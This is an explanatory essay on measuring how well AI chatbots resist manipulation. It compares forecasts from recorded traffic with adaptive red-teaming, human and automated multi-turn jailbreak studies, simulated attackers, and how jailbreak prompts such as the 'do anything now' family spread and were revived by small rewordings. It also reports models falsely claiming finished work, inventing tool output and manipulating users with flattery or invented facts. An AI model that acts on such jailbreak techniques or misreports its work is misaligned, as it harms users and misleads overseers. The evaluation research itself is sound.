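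That is a respectable result given how old and thin the WildChat data is. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that users had sent no more than two messages in about two thirds of the sampled conversations, and only a greeting in 3%. The errors were largest for the six kinds of misbehaviour most related to tools and longer tasks, such as inventing a tool's output or falsely claiming to have finished the work. These errors were about 37 times larger than those for the other kinds. WildChat contains few conversations in which such misbehaviour could happen.

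Outsiders also can't read the model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to judge dishonesty. When Williams and colleagues withheld it from the grader, the average error for dishonest behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference small enough to be chance. Sheahan and Carroll included more models and found a similarly small increase on average, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. Without the reasoning, a grader can't easily tell whether a model is concealing uncertainty or has none.

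Sheahan and Carroll then compared 15 models from four companies, using GPT-5.4 to flag apparent misalignment in the models' answers to 10,000 WildChat prompts. For 11 of the models, they compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models with entirely synthetic multi-turn conversations. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for why brief everyday chats and elaborate invented scenarios led to nearly the same order, and they don't know which is right. WildChat may measure a general tendency to behave safely that also governs a model's conduct in high-stakes situations. Or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as made-up facts or giving in too readily, which everyday chats reveal just as well. If the second explanation is right, the agreement is no evidence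 that WildChat can show how well a model resists a skilled manipulator, and Petri's overall score may not show this either.

### Who is missing from the logs

The ChatGPT sample includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It leaves out Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT doesn't keep in a user's history. It also excludes conversations with attached files, traffic from business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, and everything sent through the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their rates best represent the remaining traffic.

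These gaps matter more for manipulation than for most kinds of misbehaviour. A person who plans to extract something forbidden has a reason to use a Temporary Chat or opt out of data sharing, and anyone who wants to send thousands of attempts automatically would probably use the API. If the kettle shop's chatbot ran on an OpenAI model through the API, none of its customers' attempts to get a discount code would be in the sample. The number of attackers missing from the sample for these reasons is unknown, but it may be small, since many people who try to trick a chatbot do so out of curiosity and have no reason to hide.

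WildChat has different gaps. Its users had agreed to the release of their transcripts, which Sheahan and Carroll expected to keep out more sensitive uses. But users didn't need an account, which may have attracted some people who preferred not to identify themselves. Nobody can tell whether WildChat contains too many or too few manipulation attempts without knowing how common they are elsewhere, which is what outsiders would like to learn from it.

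Collecting more conversations from the same source wouldn't fill these gaps, though it would help with rare events. The method is weak at measuring those even among the users it covers, and OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages.

### An attacker who can't respond

A replay keeps the user's original messages, which were reactions to the old chatbot. If the new model had handled the kettle customer's earlier messages differently, the customer might have accepted the answer and left, or found a better way to manipulate the model and got the code two messages later. The replay can't show either outcome, because it ends after the new model writes one answer.

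The old chatbot's answers also stay in the transcript, and the new model may follow the pattern they set. It may be more likely to refuse if the old chatbot had already refused twice, and more likely to give in if the old chatbot had begun to do so. The replay would then test the new model in a position it might never have reached by itself.

Williams and colleagues call their method a single-turn approximation that may miss how users and models adapt to each other. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. That may well hold for overall rates of misbehaviour, since better simulation would hardly change the totals if few users adapt their messages to get around a refusal. But it could greatly change the results for those users, who matter here because multi-turn attacks consist largely of adapting to what the system says.

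The forecasts also don't measure manipulation directly. The 20 categories describe what the model did, and a grader that finds help with a violent crime doesn't record whether the user tricked the model or just asked. GPT-5.4 gave such help in about 16 of every 100,000 answers. If all 16 came from manipulation, the attack success rate would be 10% if users had made 160 attempts and 80% if they had made 20, but the forecast would be the same. The rate of such answers could also double after release because twice as many people tried, even if the model were no easier to manipulate.

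Written suites avoid this problem because the researchers know how many attacks they sent. Someone with access to the logs could also solve it by labelling the attempts in the recorded conversations and counting how many succeed with the new model, though they would still have to decide what counts as an attempt.

OpenAI describes deployment simulation as a complement to adversarial testing, not as a test of resistance to attack, and its safety reports keep the two apart. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) has one section for the simulation's forecasts and another for jailbreaks, in which simulated attackers probe the model, adapt to its answers and escalate over several messages. GPT-5.2 resisted these attacks much better than GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.4 did slightly better than GPT-5.2.

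The rate of harmful help in real traffic changed less consistently over the same releases. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the measured rate of help with non-violent crime fell by almost half, while help with violent crime rose by about a quarter, an increase small enough to be chance. A large gain in resistance to jailbreaks therefore didn't reduce every kind of harmful help, possibly because much of that help went to people who weren't using jailbreaks.

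OpenAI still tested GPT-6 Astra separately against attackers that adapt. In that test, an attacker gets a fixed number of attempts, and OpenAI counts the defence as successful only if the model withstands all of them.

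## The case for testing against determined attackers

In OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra, a single successful attack means failure, whereas in a test on recorded traffic it would barely change the average. The strict rule makes sense when attackers choose what to send. A customer who wants a discount code from the kettle shop will send what they think will work and try something else if it fails, so a test that closely matches ordinary traffic may miss what they end up sending.

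Computer security researchers test defences against determined attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should judge a defence by how well it withstands an adaptive attacker, who studies the defence, changes the attack in response and has plenty of computing power. They criticise researchers who test new defences on a fixed set of old jailbreaks, because real attackers will come up with something that isn't in the set. Their own adaptive attacks defeated twelve published defences.

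### Average failure and worst failure

Tests on traffic and tests against attackers estimate different quantities. Let x be a conversation, p(x) its share of all traffic, and f(x) the chance that the system does something forbidden in it. The expected failure rate is the average over everything users send:

E = Σ p(x) · f(x)

An attacker follows a strategy, a, which may take many conversations, and has a budget, B, of time, money or attempts. Let s(a) be the chance that the strategy obtains the forbidden behaviour at least once. The worst-case failure is the best result the attacker can reach within the budget:

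W(B) = the largest s(a) among all strategies that cost no more than B

The second formula does not include p(x), the mix of traffic, so a conversation that nobody has ever sent can determine W(B) even though it adds nothing to E.

Suppose the kettle shop is choosing between two chatbots. The shop has 100,000 conversations a month, and in 1,000 of them the customer asks for a discount code. Chatbot A refuses unless the customer uses one odd wording, which works every time and which one customer a month happens to use. Chatbot B gives in to 2% of requests, whatever the wording. A gives away one code a month and B gives away 20, so A's expected failure rate is one-twentieth of B's.

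A determined customer tries 30 different wordings, including the odd one. A is certain to give out a code. B has about a 45% chance (1 − 0.98³⁰) of giving out at least one, if the tries are independent. The customer can then use the odd wording on A 30 more times and get 30 more codes, while another 30 tries on B would yield 0.6 codes on average.

E is also easier to estimate than W(B). A random sample of conversations gives an estimate of E that may be too high or too low, and a larger sample makes it more precise. Testers can try only some of the possible strategies, so W(B) is at least as high as their best result but may be higher. Nasr and colleagues point out that a test can never prove a defence robust. A better attacker may later succeed where others failed, as when outside experts broke a version of Anthropic's classifiers that the bounty participants had not.

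Statistical forecasts of rare failures fall partway between the two. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives a formula for the chance that at least one of n future queries is riskier than some threshold. If F is the share of queries at or below the threshold, the chance is 1 − Fⁿ. If one query in 10,000 is above the threshold, the chance over 10,000 queries is about 63%. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) used between 100 and 1,000 test queries to forecast how risky the worst of up to 90,000 later ones would be, and the errors generally shrank with more test queries.

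These forecasts still assume that the queries come from a known mix. They describe the worst that is likely to turn up among many users, but a person searching for failures may find something far worse. The odd wording turned up once in the kettle shop's 100,000 conversations, but the determined customer found it within 30 tries.

### People against automated attacks

By 2024, several defences stopped nearly every automated attack in standard tests, but most of those attacks were limited to a single message. In Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, Li and colleagues let professional testers hold whole conversations instead. The table shows the share of the 240 HarmBench behaviours that the testers obtained and the share that six automated methods obtained combined.

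| Defence | Automated attacks combined | Human testers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 8.3% | 51.7% | 43.4 points |
| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% | 65.4 points |
| DERTA | 68.3% | 87.9% | 19.6 points |
| CYGNET | 0% (published by its developers) | 70.4% | Not comparable |

Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures for CYGNET, because they didn't run the automated attacks on it themselves and its developers may have given the model different instructions. They also warn against comparing success on HarmBench with success on the biosecurity questions, which had a different time limit and different grading.

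Even in the other three rows, the human and automated attacks were run under different conditions. The testers could send unlimited messages in their half hour, while each automated attack had one message, although two of the six methods could use the model's internal workings. About 92% of the successful human attacks on HarmBench took more than one message. The study therefore can't separate the advantage of being human from the advantage of having more turns, and Li and colleagues say it doesn't establish that human testers are superior.

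The results offer a small check on whether automated tests rank systems correctly. The three open defences rank in the same order under automated and human attacks. However, the automated attacks broke 20 behaviours with RR and 24 with LAT, so a developer with only those results would have thought the two about equally good. The human testers broke 57 more behaviours with LAT than with RR, though some of that difference may come from the testers, since the group changed over time and its members varied in skill.

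### What automated attackers have achieved since

Automated attacks now use several turns too. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared multi-turn conversations with single prompts on the same harmful goals and found that the conversations succeeded more often. But the single prompts came from a different method, so the extra turns may not account for the whole difference.

Adapting an attack to a particular model can make it far more successful. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA-Auto*, tried eight ready-made attacks on GPT-6 Astra, and none succeeded on more than 6.3% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. They then trained an attacker model against Astra, and it succeeded on 38.4% with one attempt per request. Attackers trained only against an older, weaker model had little success on the leading models, which suggests that training against Astra explains much of the improvement. Such training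 doesn't always help, since a rival method trained against Astra reached only 3.8%. On AdvBench, another list of harmful requests, Feng and colleagues' attacker reached 61.0%, but it had trained on 80% of that list.

Extra attempts also help attackers. Against GPT-5.4, the same method succeeded on 53.5% of requests with one attempt and on 91.8% with ten. If every request had been equally hard to get answered, ten attempts would have succeeded on more than 99.9% of them, so some requests must be much harder than others.

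In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Fixed disguises, such as encoding the request, succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Automated searches that revised their prompts in response to the model's answers succeeded on 5.0% to 8.8% of requests, depending on the model. A developer who tested only fixed disguises would have concluded that the models were almost impossible to break.

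Fable 5.1 is a partial exception. Rewording a request persuasively, without any feedback from the model, worked on it 7.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for Fable 5. Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the gap.

Franco's rates are much lower than Feng and colleagues', but the targets, attackers and judges all differ. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on comparisons like this one.

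Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, measured how much the conditions matter by running five automated multi-turn attacks under the same rules. They first gave each attack its original settings, with up to 50 exchanges with the target. They then allowed at most ten exchanges and no fresh starts, and finally also required three judges to agree that an attack had worked. These are the success rates against GPT-5:

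| Attack | Original settings | Limited budget | Limited budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| FITD | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| XTeaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

Crescendo rose from last place to second, and FITD fell from second to last. CoA succeeded much less often with the smaller budget, while most of FITD's high success rate came from a lenient judge. Zhang and colleagues conclude that success rates partly reflect how much search the researchers allowed, and they don't present their own figures as an absolute measure of safety. An estimate of W(B) means little unless the researchers also report the budget and how they judged success.

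### What the worst case leaves out

If a tester finds wording that always gets a code from chatbot A, the shop still doesn't know whether one customer a year will use it or fifty a day. Franco argues that, with millions of interactions a day, success rates like the ones he found would produce a steady stream of harmful answers. But those rates are the share of deliberate attacks that succeeded. The number of harmful answers also depends on how many people attack, which he didn't measure.

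Worst-case tests can also stop distinguishing between systems if attackers get enough attempts. Feng and colleagues estimate that 50 attempts per request would succeed on 98.0% of HarmBench requests with GPT-5.4 and 99.4% with Claude Haiku 4.5. With one attempt, the rates were 53.5% and 66.0%. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to break, but a developer usually cares about both. The four most serious attacks in Anthropic's retest took an expert 27 hours on average to find, which puts such attacks out of reach for most people who are merely curious. Nasr and colleagues accept that even the detectors they broke are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

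A chatbot that refuses everything would get a perfect worst-case score. Some of Li and colleagues' testers complained that the defended models were so cautious that nobody would want to use them. One reported that a model explaining what doctors do could start producing gibberish as soon as it mentioned disease. A detector that resists attack may also still fail on ordinary data from an unfamiliar source. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) treats resistance to attack and performance on unfamiliar data as complementary things to test.

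It is also unclear which real attackers commissioned experts represent. Li and colleagues' testers knew far more tricks than the kettle customer, but an organised criminal group with its own specialists might be more dangerous still. But criminals also face obstacles that testers don't. Li and colleagues put no limit on the number of messages within the half hour, and Franco's software made hundreds of thousands of attempts. Someone who did that on a live service might lose their account long before finding anything useful. Results from commissioned experts could therefore understate or overstate what real criminals would achieve, and the studies don't show which.

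### When one success spreads

A rare attack can become common once somebody has found it, so the security view has a good answer to the objection about frequency. Li and colleagues note that many jailbreaks written by hand already circulate widely, as the copied prompts in WildChat show.

If the determined customer posts the odd wording online and all 1,000 customers who ask for a code next month use it, chatbot A will give away 1,000 codes and B will still give away about 20. A's expected failure rate will have risen a thousandfold without any change to the chatbot. The shop correctly estimated last month's rate from its records, but it could not have learned from them how quickly the rate could rise. A tester who found the wording first could have warned the shop.

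This argument is stronger when other people can easily reuse the attack. A sentence that works for everyone is easy to copy, but a multi-turn attack that depends on reading each reply and choosing the next message well is harder to pass on, unless somebody builds that skill into software, as Feng and colleagues did.

Sharing an attack also makes it easier for the developer to find. If the shop notices the posted wording after three days and blocks it, chatbot A will have given away about 100 codes instead of 1,000. That is still five times as many as B gives away in a month.

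## Do written attackers behave like real people?

Written attacks can predict how many codes the kettle shop will lose next month only if the attackers in them behave roughly like the shop's customers. Researchers have mostly studied this resemblance with simulated users who aren't attacking anything.

### Why simulated users drift from people

Suppose the shop asks a language model to play a customer who wants a discount code. During post-training, a later stage of training, developers taught that model to be a polite, cooperative assistant that writes clearly. The model tends to keep these habits when it plays a customer, so it may thank the chatbot for refusing.

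The instructions cause a different problem because they have to state what the customer wants. The model therefore has its goal from the first message, while the real kettle customer asked about stock and thought of a discount later. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, point out that real users usually start with a vague aim and can express only part of it in any one message. Simulated people also tend to show too much knowledge in general. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which simulated people answered questions more accurately than real people and revealed information that their characters shouldn't have had.

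One model often plays every user, as GPT-5.4 does for all the fraudsters in He and colleagues' benchmark. Researchers can give it a new name and backstory each time, but its habits stay the same. In *PRISM-X* (2026), people varied their messages more from one subject to another than their simulated counterparts did. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found, for example, that real users express sadness more often when they want help with a song or poem than when they want a brand name, a difference that the study's best simulator did not reproduce.

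A language model playing a customer has nothing at stake. It doesn't own the leaking kettle it complains about, can't get bored, and won't lose its account if the shop catches it lying. Instructions can describe these pressures, but the model still has to predict how a person under them would behave.

### 451 people and 31 simulators

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how differently language models and people behave when playing the same customers. They used τ-bench, a test of customer service for an airline and a shop. A language model normally plays the customer from a written description, while the agent under test looks up and changes records. Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people online to play the customers in 165 tasks, with three conversations per task, and then had 31 models play the same customers. GPT-5.2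 was the agent in the main comparison.

About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Words such as "please" or "sorry" appeared in 15.3% of people's messages and 49.0% of GPT-4o's. People used more accusatory language when they were unhappy, while GPT-4o more often changed its request or tried another approach (19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% of people's).

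In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, ZIP code and order number, the person playing the customer typed only a name and ZIP code. The lookup failed, the person tried again, and the conversation took eight turns. When GPT-4o played the customer, it introduced itself in full sentences and arranged the return in three turns.

To compare simulators, Zhou and colleagues combined six scores into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100. Four scores describe behaviour. For each behaviour, M is how often the simulator does it and H is how often people do:

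Agreement = 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100

GPT-4o's agreement on polite wording is 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) × 100, or about 48. The fifth score compares how often the agent succeeds with the simulator and with people, on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth compares the ratings that models and people gave the agent for the same conversations. The index averages all six scores. As a benchmark, the researchers also compared the groups of people with one another.

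| Score | People compared with people | Best simulator on this score | DeepSeek-V3.1, best overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 60.8 | 45.1 |
| Sharing of information | 97.9 | 88.9 | 86.6 |
| Asking for clarification | 88.0 | 83.1 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 88.1 | 87.6 |
| Agent's success by difficulty | 91.9 | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 78.3 | 74.3 |
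| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 76.0 |

The simulators differed from people most in style, which may matter least to a tester who only wants to know whether the agent succeeds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched people on the success score despite a style score of only 26.4 and an index of 60.3. With 31 simulators, one such match could be luck, but it is a good reason not to treat the index as a measure of a simulator's usefulness.

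Most of the general-purpose simulators made the agent look better than it was. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with simulators. Zhou and colleagues describe simulated customers as an "easy mode" because they volunteer information and cooperate when the agent makes mistakes. But τ-bench's automatic check for success is unreliable. People thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations the check counted as failures.

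Models also rated the agent too generously. GPT-5.1 overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale and its overall performance by 18%, though it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

More capable models weren't reliably better at simulating people. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's models were the exception, with scores rising from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. The study didn't include GPT-5.4, the model He and colleagues used for their fraudsters, so its results don't show how well that model imitates people.

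Asking a model for more realistic behaviour didn't help much. On 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty in 13% of its messages, compared with 6% for people. It also expressed emotion less often than before, despite the instruction to show frustration. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The researchers tested only one prompt on one model, so a better prompt might still work.

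The 451 people were also playing a part. They were paid to pursue a written goal, and the flights and purchases they complained about weren't theirs. Zhou and colleagues kept only conversations in which GPT-5 judged the role-playing good enough. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. The filter may have removed some of the careless or impatient behaviour that simulators lack, in which case the true gap would be wider. The people talked only to GPT-5.2, so the study can't show whether simulators and people would rank several agents in the same order.

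### Planning trips and choosing gifts

People had more freedom in an earlier comparison, *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025). In it, 146 people used an AI assistant to plan trips and meals, choose gifts and work out how to learn a skill. They filled in profiles of their own habits and could swap a task that didn't suit them. Models playing 85 fictional people held similar conversations. GPT-4o classified most of the behaviours, and its labels agreed with manual checks in at least 89% of cases. Message length is in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process.

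| | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 2,124 | 1,856 |
| Average turns per conversation | 4.44 | 3.82 |
| Average length of a user's message | 37 tokens | 178 tokens |
| Polite conversations | 4.71% | 99.84% |
| Conversations with only positive feedback | 25.05% | 99.62% |
| Conversations with a promise to follow the advice | 13.61% | 95.58% |

Real people were usually neutral. They were rude in only 0.14% of conversations and gave no feedback in most. They tended to build a plan step by step, while simulated users more often asked for all of it at once, except when choosing gifts. Both groups usually covered the whole plan before going into detail.

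People talked to assistants from several companies and had 79 tasks, while simulated users talked only to OpenAI's assistants and had 22. Those differences could explain a modest gap, but hardly one between 5% and 100%. The gap in politeness is much larger than in Zhou and colleagues' study, partly because Wang and colleagues judged the tone of whole conversations instead of looking for polite words in each message. Both studies found simulated users far more polite than people, but neither gives a general figure for the difference.

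*PRISM-X* also rated users' sycophancy, or how readily they agreed with and praised the assistant, on a ten-point scale. Real users averaged 1.18, with 90% getting the lowest score, while simulated users averaged 3.41.

### Simulators trained on real messages

If post-training is to blame, a model trained to write like a user instead of an assistant should simulate users better. Suh and colleagues tested this by training copies of the same small assistant against different simulated users, then having 283 people compare the results. People preferred the assistant trained against an ordinary role-playing model to the untrained one 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. The figure was 58% for the assistant trained against a model that had learned from users' messages in WildChat.

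On a separate automated test, personas such as "impatient" improved the role-playing simulator but didn't close the gap. Using a larger role-playing model didn't help further, but using a larger model trained on users' messages did.

Zhou and colleagues also tested four models trained for user simulation or humanlike behaviour. These scored between 46.9 and 67.2, below the best general-purpose models. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the models were too small to follow the detailed role-play instructions.

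The two findings are compatible because the tasks differ. Suh and colleagues needed a simulator that reacts like a typical user, while τ-bench needs one that pursues a particular goal and gives the right booking number. Attack suites are closer to τ-bench, since researchers usually set the forbidden goal in advance. A simulator that writes like a real person but doesn't stick to that goal would be of little use.

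### From customers to attackers

None of these people were trying to manipulate anything, so applying the results to attackers is an inference. Some of the differences might matter less for attackers. Excessive politeness is unrealistic in a customer, but a manipulator has good reason to be polite. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analysed a challenge in which people tried to jailbreak a model. Among attempts that used a single technique, the most common was placing the request in a harmless context, which 36 participants tried. It was also the only technique that appeared in at least one successful attack on each of the nine tasks.

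Other differences could distort a test. A simulated attacker that explains its whole story in the first message is easier to detect than the kettle customer, who mixed the story with a real complaint, so a detector would look better than it is. An attacker that changes its approach after every refusal may find a weakness that a real person, repeating the same demand, would miss, which would make the chatbot look worse than it is. One that rates replies as generously as GPT-5.1 did may mistake a vague answer for success and stop too early, which would make the chatbot look better than it is. Because these errors go in different directions, developers can't correct for all of them by adding a fixed margin.

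A model may also play a manipulator badly because its training discourages the role. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) tested how well models portray fictional characters and concluded that safety training makes their villains less convincing. The models played some villains worse than others. Roger of Conté, a fantasy villain, received an average penalty of 3.84, while Old Whateley, from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, received only 1.11, though the researchers described both as malicious and manipulative.

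An attacker can be effective without resembling a real person. Feng and colleagues trained their attacker to obtain forbidden answers, and it obtained many from GPT-6 Astra, but the training did not reward it for behaving like a human. Its success is therefore evidence of which attacks can work on the model, but little evidence of what users will try.

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) sorts behaviours into those that simulators capture, miss or invent, but it too covers ordinary work such as coding and writing. A comparable study of attackers would need people who want forbidden answers for themselves, and researchers can't easily recruit them.

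### How early jailbreaks spread

Public forums provide some direct evidence about real attackers. Shen and colleagues traced how the 1,405 jailbreak prompts in JailbreakHub moved between Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites. They sorted the prompts into 131 groups, which they call communities, based on how many characters differed between each pair. About 91% of the groups had fewer than nine prompts. These small groups typically came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The 11 larger groups averaged 24 accounts and 208 days.

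Prompts generally appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached websites an average of 23 days later. The earliest family of prompts, built around a character who can "do anything now", appeared on one Reddit forum on 8 January 2023. Variants began appearing on other forums and on Discord about a month later. Another family took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, apparently because its users had asked one another not to post the prompts publicly, where developers might find them.

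Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 did so only once. Another 28 kept working on their prompts for more than 100 days. The most active of these refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days, and soon moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Bard. Jailbreak prompts were longest in the three months of 2023 when OpenAI released updated versions of ChatGPT, which suggests that some people were adapting to the updates.

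An update in November 2023 stopped most of the prompts in the larger families from working. In Shen and colleagues' tests, the prompts' average success rate fell from 67.1% with the June version to 10.3%. Small changes of wording made many of them work again. When the researchers introduced typing errors into 10% of the best prompt's words, its success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%.

This history makes fixed scripts look more realistic than they did in the kettle shop example. Someone who pastes a prompt from a website and leaves when it fails behaves much like a script that ignores the chatbot's replies, and a developer can reproduce that attack exactly by copying the text. The few people who keep revising their prompts are harder to reproduce, but they write the prompts that others copy. A test suite copied from websites would also have been more than three weeks behind their prompts on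 average.

However, forums give only a partial view of attackers. People share prompts they think are good, so failed attempts are mostly missing. They also share prompts without the conversations that followed, so Shen and colleagues' data can't show how people react when a chatbot refuses. The data stops in December 2023, before automated attackers could write and revise multi-turn attacks as well as they can now.

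### Are real jailbreaks more complex than ordinary conversations?

If real attackers mostly write simple messages, elaborate attacks written by researchers may be preparing developers for the wrong kind of attacker. To find out whether they do, Creo and colleagues labelled 2,224,629 conversations from six public collections. They compared the users' messages in a sample of 103,981 on 12 measures of complexity, including length, variety of vocabulary, reading difficulty and how far software could compress the text.

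Jailbreaks were hardly more complex than normal conversations. The average effect size was 0.016 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no difference. At that size, picking the more complex of two messages would identify the jailbreak about 50.8% of the time (the AUC). The largest difference was in length (0.20, or about 60% of the time). Creo and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks are limited by human ingenuity, and they see no endless arms race between attackers and developers.

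The average difference of 0.016 is less informative than it looks, partly because positive and negative differences cancel out. For example, jailbreaks were longer (0.20) but used a less varied vocabulary (−0.18). Also, a third of the 36 comparisons in the average are between successful and unsuccessful jailbreaks, not between jailbreaks and normal conversations. Still, only three of the 36 differences were larger than 0.15 in either direction, so the finding of little difference doesn't depend on the averaging.

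The labels are a more serious problem. Creo and colleagues used software that scores text from 0 to 1 for toxicity, such as insults and obscenity. They labeled a conversation an unsuccessful jailbreak if only the user's text scored above 0.5, a successful jailbreak if the assistant's did too, and normal otherwise. About 5% of the conversations qualified as jailbreaks.

This rule doesn't even match the paper's own definition, under which any conversation that produces harmful content is a jailbreak, whatever the user intended. A polite user who obtains harmful content meets the definition, but the rule files the conversation under normal. Hu and colleagues use a different rule for their detector. They label a conversation a jailbreak if the assistant produces harmful content because the user manipulated it. The two rules disagree about simple cases:

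| Conversation | Creo and colleagues' rule | Hu and colleagues' rule | Manipulation attempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer swears about a late delivery and gets an apology | Unsuccessful jailbreak | Safe | No |
| A user swears while asking for a crude joke, which the rules allow, and gets one | Successful jailbreak | Safe | No |
| A polite user poses as a student and gets forbidden instructions | Normal | Jailbreak | Yes |
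| The same user gets a refusal | Normal | Safe | Yes |

Hu and colleagues' rule handles successful manipulators correctly but ignores failed attempts, which a study of attackers would need to include. It also requires someone to judge whether manipulation took place. Making that judgment for two million conversations is much harder than running a toxicity filter on them.

Shen and colleagues' tests suggest that the toxicity rule misses a lot, since a model can explain a fraud in polite language. They scored models' answers with a different toxicity tool but the same threshold of 0.5. Only 0.01% of the answers to the "do anything now" family of prompts were toxic. Even for a family that demanded swearing in every sentence, only a little over 22% were. Some of the non-toxic answers were refusals, but many can't have been, because the prompts they tested got forbidden answers from GPT-3.5 68.5%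 of the time on average.

Wrong labels would also tend to hide a real difference. If polite manipulators are labeled as normal users and angry customers as jailbreakers, the two groups will look more alike than attackers and ordinary users really are. Shen and colleagues, whose labels came mainly from the people who had posted the prompts, found a clearer difference in length. Jailbreak prompts averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times as long as other shared prompts. But people may be more likely to share long prompts than short ones, so this comparison could exaggerate the difference.

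Even with correct labels, we couldn't be sure whether real attackers are simple. Creo and colleagues measured each message separately, except for two measures of how well neighbouring messages fit together. None of the kettle customer's messages would score as complex. The chatbot's difficulty came from the combination of a true complaint, a possibly false claim about a colleague and an offer to drop the refund in one conversation, which measures of vocabulary or sentence length wouldn't capture.

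## Which languages, cultures and social situations are missing?

The kettle customer writes in misspelt English, appeals to what a colleague supposedly said on the phone, and has a real grievance against the shop. A test suite could vary each of these. Spelling is part of language, as are dialect, script and code-switching (moving between languages within one conversation). The appeal to a colleague also depends on culture, because people in different places disagree about whose word counts, what is shameful, how politely to address a stranger and which excuses are believable. The grievance comes from the customer's social position, which includes their age, expertise, state of mind and relationship to whoever stands to lose.

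### What translation leaves unchanged

If the shop translated its marketing-student attack into Tamil, a careful translator would probably produce correct written Tamil and leave out Tanglish, the style many Tamil speakers use in informal messages, typing in Latin letters and mixing in English words.

Translating a conversation in which the user is a student who needs an example for an essay would add nothing about culture, because a translator has no reason to change the user's excuse. Where shoppers usually bargain, a customer may feel no need for an excuse, and asking three times for a lower price may be normal. In a town where the shop owner knows most families, a customer might mention an uncle who has shopped there for years.

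Translation also can't change the speaker from the student to a 13-year-old using a parent's account, or to a recently widowed man who is too upset to read the returns policy. Both might ask for the same code, but the shop would probably want its chatbot to answer them differently.

MultiJail, an earlier collection that *Guarding the Guardrails* discusses, consists of English jailbreak prompts that researchers translated by hand into nine languages. Recruiting people to write new attacks doesn't always add variety either. For example, the testers behind Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks were all native English speakers from the United States or Canada.

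Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) translated their benchmark, *CogManip*, from Chinese into English. Like Akbulut and colleagues' study, it tests whether AI systems manipulate users. The researchers wrote a few scenarios by hand, had Gemini 3.1 Pro generate most of the rest, and kept 1,000 after screening. Baidu's translation software produced the English version, and two bilingual experts checked a random 10% by translating it back into Chinese.

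Translating back can reveal a change in meaning, but it can't show that a situation is unusual for English speakers. In one example scenario, a person near retirement has to choose between bank deposits, government bonds, wealth-management products and trusts with variable returns, which is a familiar choice in China. The English version would make sense, but a British pensioner might care more about whether to buy an annuity.

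Yue and colleagues found that the manipulation tactics of 13 models varied with the social situation. The models used flattery and encouraged dependence most often when users wanted emotional support. They invented facts and falsely appealed to authority more often in conversations about purchases, life plans and public issues. Leaving emotional-support conversations out of a suite would therefore make flattery and encouraging dependence look less common. However, GPT-4o played all the users, whatever their age or weaknesses, and also judged the conversations. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that manipulation depends on culture and that simulated users may lack people's unpredictable emotions and ways of resisting.

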